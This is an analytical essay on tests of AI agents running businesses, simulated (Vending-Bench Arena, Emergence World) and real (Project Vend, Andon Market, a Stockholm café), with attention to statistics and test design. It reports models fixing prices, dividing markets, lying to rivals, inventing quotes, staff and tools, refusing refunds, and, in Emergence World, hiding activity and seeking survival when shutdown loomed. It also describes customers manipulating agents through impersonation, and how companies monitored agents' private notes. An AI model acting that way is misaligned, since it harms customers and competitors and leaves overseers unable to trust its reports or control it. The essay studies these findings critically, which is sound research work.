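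TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the runs, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts are better evidence of how far a manager's word can be trusted than of harm to customers. A cartel that never breaks costs customers the most, while a manager that undercuts an agreed minimum price may bring prices down. A manager that makes more agreements can also break more of them. It would be more useful to know how many agreements each model made, how long they lasted and what customers paid while they held.

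Opus 5 broke truces but still finished the round behind Sol. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Vending Times ranks Opus 5 first, but it uses Opus 5's average from runs without rivals.

At one point Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar schemes, including setting minimum prices and dividing products between the machines. Knowing the law therefore did not reliably restrain it.

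Arena lacks the two benchmarks that make the pricing game useful, the monopoly price and the competitive price. A cartel that agrees on $2.50 for a soda does little harm if the managers would have charged $2.45 anyway. To measure the harm, Andon Labs could give one manager control of all the machines and treat its prices as the monopoly level. The competitive level is harder to obtain, because managers might collude tacitly even without email. But a program should be able to use the simulation's demand formula to find the prices at which no manager could gain by changing its own price. The index used in the pricing game would then work in Arena too.

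### Detecting collusion and making it unprofitable

The law treats open agreement and tacit collusion differently. According to ProMarket, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits anticompetitive concerted action, including price fixing. Sellers that collude tacitly, by watching one another's prices and keeping their own high, may have made no agreement. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities have been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because they believed people could seldom manage it, an assumption that may not hold for algorithms.

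The emails in Arena and the messages in Anthropic's private channel are the kind of evidence an investigator would look for in a human cartel. But Lee notes that the law has not settled who is liable when no person intended to collude.

Tacit collusion leaves no messages between sellers for an investigator to find. Lee's results show that searching the sellers' private notes instead could be badly misleading. Words such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in 34% of DeepSeek's notes and only 0.1% of GPT's, yet in the single-model markets, DeepSeek charged the lowest average price and GPT the highest.

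Testing the seller's behaviour is more reliable. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of the industry, which they could never do with a human manager. They could then force a price cut and watch the response. For a language model, they would also need the prompt, the saved notes and the exact version of the model. That version may be hard to get because providers can change a model without notice. Lee could not rule out such a change even between two batches of runs on consecutive days.

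Banning collusion in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it may not work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such a ban in *Institutional AI* (2026), where pairs of language-model firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. They ran 90 simulations for each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban and outside enforcement. Lee reports that enforcement reduced collusion but the ban alone did not. Pairs of different models also colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, consistent with Lee's finding that mixing models does not reliably help.

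A written ban on collusion may fail because a seller that matches its rivals' prices does not classify this as collusion. Enforcement can act on the outcome instead. In Lee's four-seller game, a perfect cartel earns each member about 0.12 more per round than competition would. If an authority has a 1% chance of catching the cartel in any round, each member's fine must exceed 12, or about 60 rounds of monopoly profit, to make collusion unprofitable on average. This assumes that sellers weigh the risk of a fine correctly. In the marketplace tests of Yang and colleagues, language-model sellers did not correct their behaviour when the rules only stated a penalty in advance, so a researcher should also impose some fines during the run.

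Enforcement also has to cover more than matching prices. In an earlier experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, firms that could not communicate divided the market, each withdrawing from the product its rival could make more cheaply. Opus 5 proposed a similar division of products after raising the legal problem with fixing prices. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that each learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without any agreement. An enforcement program for Arena should therefore monitor each machine's products and suppliers as well as its displayed prices.

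## Separating real findings from effects of the test set-up

An AI seller may fix prices because doing so is profitable, because of a phrase in its prompt, or because of an error in the simulator. The behaviour may also appear in only one unusual run out of many. If profit is the cause, the price-fixing should persist when the researcher rewords the prompt, corrects the simulator or repeats the run, but weaken when the researcher removes the profit.

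### Chance

Andon Labs counted price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Claude Opus 4.8. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this wide arising by luck. Suppose the choice of model made no difference, so that the same 13 of the 24 runs would have produced a cartel anyway. The probability that exactly *k* of those 13 fall among Fable 5's 12 runs is

P(*k*) = C(13, *k*) × C(11, 12 − *k*) / C(24, 12)

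where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For 9, 10, 11 and 12 cartels, the probabilities add up to 0.05. An equally lopsided result against Opus 4.8 is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. One more cartel for Fable 5, or one fewer for Opus 4.8, would have brought it down to 0.04.

The two models may still behave differently despite a p-value of 0.10. If their true rates were 75% and 33%, an experiment with 12 runs per model would reach significance only about 42% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 26 runs per model, or more than 100 per model if the true rates were 60% and 40%. Planning for the larger number is safer, because a gap noticed in a small sample is often wider than the real one.

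However, more runs would not explain the difference. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel, but this explains only part of the difference. After adjusting for the number of emails, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 still wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

Zheng and colleagues used only five or ten training seeds per experiment in The AI Economist, but they compared average scores over thousands of episodes, and such averages can differ clearly after a few repeats. A yes-or-no outcome carries much less information. With five runs per model, even a difference of four cartels for one model and one for the other gives a p-value of 0.21. The seeds also cover more variation, because each one involves training new taxpayers and a new designer, whereas all 12 Fable 5 runs use the same trained model.

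Counting emails instead of runs can make a sample look larger than it is. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena with 13 models. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a threat. If every email were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. But emails in the same run influence one another, so Li and colleagues resampled whole runs and obtained a range of 8.9% to 16.6%, about three times as wide. The 2,583 emails therefore estimate this rate less precisely than 300 independent emails would.

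### The wording of the prompt

Fish and colleagues showed that small changes of emphasis can move prices, using two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. Explicit rules against misconduct have had mixed effects. In the pricing game of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit charged 1.554 on average and captured about 20% of the extra profit available to a cartel, with a margin of ±16 points. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, the average price fell to 1.474 and the extra profit to zero. In *Institutional AI*, however, a written ban alone did not reduce collusion. The games differed, and the first had little collusion to remove, which may have made the ban's task easier there.

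*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions to cheat. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

Vending-Bench gives its managers no instruction to cheat and no rule against it. Li and colleagues checked this by searching the 52 of 58 prompt records they could read, and found no terms for deception or collusion. But *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt containing a threat to shut down underperforming agents. That threat gives a manager a reason to cheat beyond increasing its bank balance. Li and colleagues call the misconduct in Arena unelicited, which is too strong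 for any run that included the threat.

Fees can have similar effects. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a Harvard Business School study with Andon Labs in which 20 models ran simulated vending businesses. Their logs showed that, because reasoning cost money, the models went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. If a researcher removed the fee for reasoning, the models might grant more refunds even though each refund would cost the same.

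Rerunning the test with one component removed or replaced, called an ablation, would separate these influences. No published ablation of the Vending-Bench prompt seems to exist. A useful one would run the same models on four prompts: with and without the shutdown threat, each with and without a rule against lying and price fixing. A fifth prompt could replace "make as much money as possible" with "run a good shop" while keeping the payoffs the same. If invented quotes disappeared with that wording, the instruction to maximise would explain them better than the absence of penalties.

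The prompt stays the same throughout a run, so something else must cause changes in conduct within the run. Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the recipient had recently sent the sender one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. The result for recent misaligned emails held in every check they made. The result for stock shortages weakened to 1.36 and 1.31 when other models classified the emails, and neither figure was statistically significant. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but they could measure this for only 196 emails.

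The odds of misconduct also fell by about 10% every 30 days, or nearly three-quarters over the year. This decline doesn't fit well with agents responding only to incentives, since they should then have become less honest towards the end, when they had little future business to lose. It also doesn't fit well with agents gradually learning that lying pays, since they should then have lied more with experience. It suggests that models start the year with these habits and that some of the habits fade, perhaps as trading relationships become routine.

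### Whether the agent knows that it is in a test

Several models have shown that they recognise the simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding money from a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it, calling it market stabilisation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* says Claude indicated it knew the shop was not real.

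One objection is that such a model is only playing a game. Bankrupting your family at Monopoly does not make you a ruthless landlord, and a model that keeps an imaginary customer's $3 has harmed nobody. On this view, the misconduct shows that the model understood the rules but is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder replies that people can tell a video game from life, but it is less clear that models distinguish a simulation from reality reliably enough to restrain what they do. This is a good reason for caution and shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to deploy the model, but it is not evidence that the model would cheat in a real shop.

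Fable 5's refusals are harder to reconcile with the objection. It would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it regarded everything in the simulation as harmless play, it had no reason to refuse fraud but accept price fixing. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it would do. A simpler possibility is that its training covered fraud more thoroughly than cartels.

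Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. A manager that suspects a test may behave well because of it, so good results are open to the same doubt as bad ones. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models days before reports of its conduct in Arena. Both findings could be correct, because a model can be honest in most tests and still deceive its rivals in a year-long contest for profit. It may also recognise some tests more easily than others.

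Researchers can test the objection by changing what the agent believes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) repeatedly offers an agent a secret tool for colluding and varies the wording of the offer. One version reminds the agent that this is a game simulation in which no real players are harmed. Others say that the opponents are AI models or that refusing would protect nobody. Another calls the tool cheating against opponents who trust the agent to play fairly. If agents collude mainly because they think the stakes aren't real, they should accept more often when reminded that the game is a simulation and less often when told that the tool is cheating.

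The same method would work in Vending-Bench. Researchers could tell the manager in one set of runs that the customers are simulated, and in another set make everything it sees suggest that they are real. Searching the logs for the word "simulation" is a weaker check, because a model may treat a run as a test without writing that down.

### Faults in the simulator and the scoring

A false statement may look like a lie when the simulator gave the agent no way to know the truth. Li and colleagues had a program compare the claims in each email with the simulator's event log. They found 137 false claims about payments and 70 about transfers of goods between agents. The agents could look up any payment in their bank records, and 73% of the false payment claims came within a simulated day of the agent checking those records. The agents had no such record for transfers. Adding a transfer history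 and rerunning the simulation would show how many of the 70 false transfer claims were caused by its absence.

The scoring program can also cause errors. An agent's cash balance changes during the day, so checking its claims against a single recorded balance made honest statements look false. Li and colleagues therefore excluded same-day balance claims from their count of false statements.

The remaining errors matter because false claims make up about 65% of the emails classed as misaligned. Among 131 such emails with available reasoning, the main classifier found no case where the reasoning confirmed an intent to mislead. Classifiers built on two other models found four and five cases in similar samples. All three had only summaries of the agents' reasoning, so they could have missed some intent. Excluding the false claims reduces the share of emails classed as misaligned from 12.6% to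 about 4.4%, but other misaligned emails still appear in 17 of the 20 runs.

Li and colleagues argue that confusion does not explain the false claims, because agents kept 57% of the promises to transfer goods or money that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral ones. This shows that the agents could carry out their plans, but not that they knew their statements about the past were false.

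Eugene Soltes, who led the Harvard study, is more certain, and told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident". But he was speaking of refused refunds and price fixing, and Li and colleagues also found that confirmed intent was concentrated in collusion. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. There is good evidence of deliberate price fixing, but much of what looks like lying between agents may be carelessness.

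### Emergence World

Emergence World is a simulated town in which language-model agents live for weeks, and the press widely reported its results as a comparison of AI models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment, which the authors' company, Emergence AI, released in May. Five copies of the town each began with ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four copies each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

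Agents had more than 120 tools and over 40 places to visit. They needed energy to survive, could give or steal credits, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents were able to break them. The survival and deception figures below come from Akkil and colleagues, and the crime counts come from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*.

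| Model | Survivors, of 10 | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

Akkil and colleagues themselves count 237 violations in the mixed town, and neither source explains the difference. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so no agent can have beaten another to death, although a viral video claimed that Grok "killed everyone". GPT-5-mini's agents died after neglecting their own needs, which is more a failure of competence than of conduct.

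Claude's town had no crimes but the most verified deceptions, mostly by agents who claimed to have no credits left and begged for more. Comparing the totals is misleading because the runs differed in length. Claude's town had 18 deceptions in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while Grok's had four in four days, or about one a day. Akkil and colleagues checked each accusation against the credit records and other logs. This was essential, because they verified only 12 of the 28 deceptions that an AI classifier had flagged in the mixed town. In some of the rejected cases, the classifier had misclassified truthful reports of theft as fabrications.

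The table shows one run per town. One run can prove that an outcome is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often that outcome happens. After a single peaceful run, a chance of collapse as high as 95% still can't be ruled out at the usual 5% significance level. Ten agents in the same run are not ten independent observations, because one theft can provoke the next.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time. The strength of this evidence depends on the exact number of runs. If Claude's town survived in all three runs and Grok's collapsed in all three, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.10. With four runs each, it would be 0.03. Akkil and colleagues present their results as illustrations and make no statistical claim about which model is better, but the headlines left out this caution.

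Their most interesting claim is that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Yet three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so agents with the same model and neighbours can differ more than tenfold. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, which makes it hard to separate the influence of their neighbours from that of their roles or luck. Claude's supposed drift towards crime, from zero to 0.04%, consists of three acts by one agent.

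In September, Emergence AI released a second experiment. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that seven identical worlds, each run by different models, operated for 16 days while researchers staged crises such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) gives the number of simulations as eight. Emergence AI says that agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, tried to hide their activities and developed a language that human observers struggled to follow. When they thought people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive.

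Staging a crisis is a reasonable way to study rare events. But the researchers decide how often the agents face one, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often agents would misbehave in ordinary operation. To attribute the vote to the misinformation, the researchers would also need several runs of an otherwise identical world without it. The private language and the concealment could have appeared in a town without a staged crisis as well.

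### What a report should disclose

Akkil and colleagues released their prompts, settings and logs for the representative runs. Andon Labs does not distribute Arena publicly, though researchers can ask for access. Readers of any such test need at least the following before they can judge its findings:

- the number of runs for each set-up, with the results of all of them and the reason for choosing any "representative" one
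- the full prompt, including threats and fees, and the results with other wordings
- the exact model versions and reasoning settings
- every event that the researchers staged, and what happened in matching runs without it
- signs that the agents recognised the test, and how they behaved when they did
- the definition of misconduct, the scorer's error rate and the logs needed to check both
- any simulator faults found later, with the scores before and after correction

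## Comparing simulated shops with real ones run by AI

Andon Labs has also put language models in charge of real vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The models running simulated shops invented rival quotes and withheld refunds, while those running real businesses more often gave goods away, made promises they could not keep and let staff arrive late.

### Project Vend

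Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the earliest of these businesses, a small refrigerator with some baskets and a checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack under the name Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler without telling the model. The model's email tool could not send real emails, so the suppliers were still simulated, although the customers and goods were real.

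Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused to supply dangerous ones, but it was bad at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans sell for $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all the customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

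On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that it had no body, and it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in its notes, in which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set this off, but concedes that the set-up was misleading, since Claudius believed it was using email when its messages went through Slack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already shown this kind of breakdown in the Vending-Bench simulation, when it appealed to the FBI.

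The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now browse the web, keep customer records, see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had to research cost and delivery time before quoting a price, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

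A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, supervising Claudius and setting its sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour's management. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour had much the same weaknesses as Claudius.

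The models, tools and procedures all changed within a few months, so it is hard to say which change helped most. Anthropic notes that its employees, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing for deals. That would have raised profits even if Claudius had learned nothing.

Claudius and Seymour remained naive about law and authority. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one person's unsupported account of a vote and announced that an employee was the new chief executive.

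### Customers who try to trick the manager

Anthropic then handed Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* for an adversarial test that the company did not control. The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the agent was soon manipulated. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. The result is good evidence that determined people could defeat the agent, but ordinary shoppers would not try nearly so hard.

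The customers of the seven office machines that Andon Labs ran in 2025 were almost as hostile, and people at each site usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the machines sold just over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 users, and no agent made a meaningful profit. One agent held a happy hour at which everything cost $1, accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. After a customer questioned the plan, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

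In another case, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase. Vending-Bench has no such check, so a simulated manager's final balance includes all its mistakes, while the accounts of the real machines leave out some of the worst ones.

Andon Labs also used language models to monitor the agents. Some of these monitors read short, overlapping stretches of an agent's messages as they appeared and reported obvious problems. A reasoning model later reviewed much longer stretches, because it is often impossible to tell from a short excerpt whether a statement is true. The company told the agents that nobody else could see their private notes, but monitored the notes too.

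Almost all the deception Andon Labs found served to please a customer. GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart and, when challenged, supplied the tool's name and a list of its inputs. The small model gpt-oss-20b invented four members of a pricing team and, on another occasion, a safety inspection report. The AI managers of real shops were therefore no more honest than the simulated ones. Their lies only kept a customer satisfied until somebody checked, whereas lies in Vending-Bench usually won the manager a discount.

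### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit (The Next Web, *The AI store manager fired its first human*, 2026). Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired staff after phone or video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, because it thought doing so would put good candidates off.

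Some of Luna's mistakes would be hard to make in Vending-Bench. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that errors in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The goods have no price labels, so customers have to ask Luna by telephone. When two visitors from a Boston hospital came to the shop, Luna was offline and the human employee was not authorised to take money. They spent about two weeks buying two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

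Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. Accounts in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Moneywise, etailment (2026) and bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that draws on Bloomberg, show how much people still did.

| Task | Luna | Andon Labs' staff |
|---|---|---|
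| Premises | Designed the shop and hired contractors | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
| Stock | Chose and ordered goods | Approved large purchases |
| Shifts | Wrote the rota and cancelled shifts | Got weekend staffing changed and sorted out pay for cancelled shifts |
| Employment law | Overlooked some rules unless employees raised them | Stepped in several times |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Raised the matter, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

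Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. According to News Anyway (2026), a monitoring program constantly checks Luna's behaviour against its prompt and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. One of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions when following them would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it had mistaken for a loose coaster.

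### Luna's finances after five months

By September 2026, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. The blog LobsterBlog, drawing on a report in *TIME*, gives the balance as $61,186. According to etailment, the shop's revenue was about $20,000 and the fees for running the AI were about the same.

These figures almost certainly leave out a large part of the cost. Revenue and AI fees roughly cancel out, so Luna's other spending comes to about $39,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, which would leave about $1,300 for decorating, stock and wages. But Spider's Web gives hourly pay of $22 to $24, and one full-time worker at the lower rate costs about $19,000 over five months. Andon Labs probably pays the wages, the rent or both from outside Luna's budget.

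Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. If both worked 40 hours a week throughout, rent, wages and AI fees came to about $95,000, against sales of $20,000. The shop would then have lost at least $75,000, nearly twice the fall in its balance, before paying for stock.

Luna once calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, but its daily sales averaged about $130. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had also predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely.

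SFGate's reporter, whose September visit is quoted on Slashdot, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. When he tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. He also objected that the experiment cannot show much about whether the agent can run a shop, because people have to approve its decisions. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The publicity is useful to the company, but the shop also displays its falling balance on monitors, which a promotional stunt would hardly need to do.

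### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

According to TechFeed, Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee it later dismissed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and opened the shop 68 minutes late on one solo shift, but Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals. The employee had also charged snacks to the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

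Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. LobsterBlog says Luna proposed dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs had made clear that this was the desired outcome. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* says more neutrally that Luna changed its recommendation after further guidance.

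Accounts differ on whether the employee had received a warning. The Next Web describes progressive warnings and extra training over several months, while *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) says there was no warning. etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning, presumably across the whole staff. If Luna had given no formal warning, its first recommendation was correct under its own handbook, and the people who pressed for dismissal skipped a step. LobsterBlog attributes the mild recommendation to kindness learned in training, but a manager that followed the written procedure would have recommended the same thing. Luna's clearer failure was to let the lateness continue for months without consulting its own rules.

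Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models. Such a replay can compare how severely the models judge the same record, but it cannot show whether any of them would have noticed the problem without being asked unless it begins months earlier.

Luna was less lenient in other cases. SUCCESS reports that it updated the handbook after security footage showed an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour, and that it set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. No other account confirms the pay gap, though it fits the range of $22 to $24. Luna seems to have been stricter when it wrote rules or set wages than when an employee sent it a message. In July, an employee wrote to say they would be half an hour late, and Luna replied "no stress, get here safe". The employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged no issue.

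### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, while Mona hires them and orders supplies. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account of the opening weeks. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. A business can sell well early on and still lose money, especially when people come out of curiosity.

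Many of Mona's mistakes came from not understanding a kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

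The real café wasted the time of people outside the business. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. A simulated manager can waste only simulated people's time. Even in a real business, the final balance would not include this harm, because the café does not pay for the officials' work.

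### Simulated and real managers compared

| | Simulated shops | Real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | The best managers turn $500 into over $15,000 in a year | The office machines lost money at first and later made some; Andon Market and the café have struggled |
| Pricing | Managers adjust prices to a fixed demand formula | Claudius often sold below cost; Luna often charged too much |
| Suppliers | Several models invented rival quotes or kept unpaid goods | Agents had few chances to bargain and placed mistaken orders |
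| Persuasion | Several models refused valid refund requests | Customers obtained discounts, credit and free stock |
| Staff | None | Luna overlooked lateness and readily gave time off |

Real prices are harder to set because the manager has less to learn from. Luna asked $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. Under Vending-Bench's demand formula, with an elasticity of 1.5 as in the cola example, that 92% markup would end sales altogether, and the manager would notice within days. Andon Market's sales of $130 a day are worth fewer than five of its $28 mugs and are spread across a whole shop of different goods, so an unsold book could mean a bad price, little interest or few visitors.

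Customers also have alternatives that the formula leaves out. In Anthropic's office, Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take it for free. It kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

There is too little evidence to show that agents treat real suppliers better than simulated ones. In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs itself played the wholesaler. An Andon Market employee says that many of the shop's goods come from Amazon, where a false claim about a rival's quote would not change the price. A model that lies readily in Vending-Bench might behave well at Andon Market only because it has little to gain from lying there.

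### Why real managers gave in more easily

Rent and wages explain much of the difference in profit. A simulated manager pays $2 a day for its machine, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. Luna's sales were $130 a day. If the shop had paid Vending-Bench's fee instead of rent, had no wages to pay, and spent half of sales on stock, it would have earned about $63 a day before AI fees. That is $23,000 a year, more than the best score on Vending-Bench.

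High costs cannot explain the discounts, because they should make a manager less generous. A more likely cause is that real customers argue. In Vending-Bench, customers at the machine never ask for a lower price, and the manager can ignore complaints without further trouble. In Anthropic's office, customers replied at once on Slack and came back the next day with another argument.

Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame the models' training to be helpful. A chatbot learns to satisfy the person it is talking to, and in a real shop that person is usually a customer who wants something. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal effectively counteracted this, which suggests the agent's priorities depended heavily on who had written to it most recently.

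Leniency is sometimes good business, which complicates the comparison. The clerk who complained about Luna's checklist also called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility over time off. An employee who feels well treated may stay longer, and a customer who gets a refund may come back. Vending-Bench's published rules reward neither kind of goodwill. Still, goodwill could not come close to justifying $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

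The law seems to have restrained the agents very little. They offered an illegal contract and an illegal wage because they did not know or did not consider the rules, and stopped when a person corrected them. To reproduce a real shop, Vending-Bench would therefore need both a list of laws and someone who notices violations and can respond to them.

### Different models, prompts and safeguards

The contrast could also come from comparing different models. Claudius ran on models from 2025, while the clearest reports of ruthless simulated managers concern models from 2026. In early 2025, simulated managers also failed mostly through confusion. From Project Vend alone, one could argue that newer models are more ruthless in real shops as well as simulated ones.

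At Andon Market, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 when it excused the employee who came 91 minutes late. The same model had often formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, so the choice of model is less likely to explain the whole contrast. However, being kind to an employee and conspiring with a competitor are very different acts, and a human manager could easily do both.

How the dismissal compares with the simulations depends on which model was running the real shop. TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna used at launch. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 when it ran a simulated shop alone. If Opus 4.8 was also running the real shop, its mild behaviour there hardly differs from its behaviour in that simulation.

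Differences between prompts probably matter less than one might expect, because the simulated and real managers were both told to make a profit. At least one simulated contest also threatened poor performers with shutdown, but Claudius gave in to customers even though it faced bankruptcy in the first phase and had a supervisor with sales targets in the second. The simulated managers may also have been more willing to cheat because they were aware of being in a simulation.

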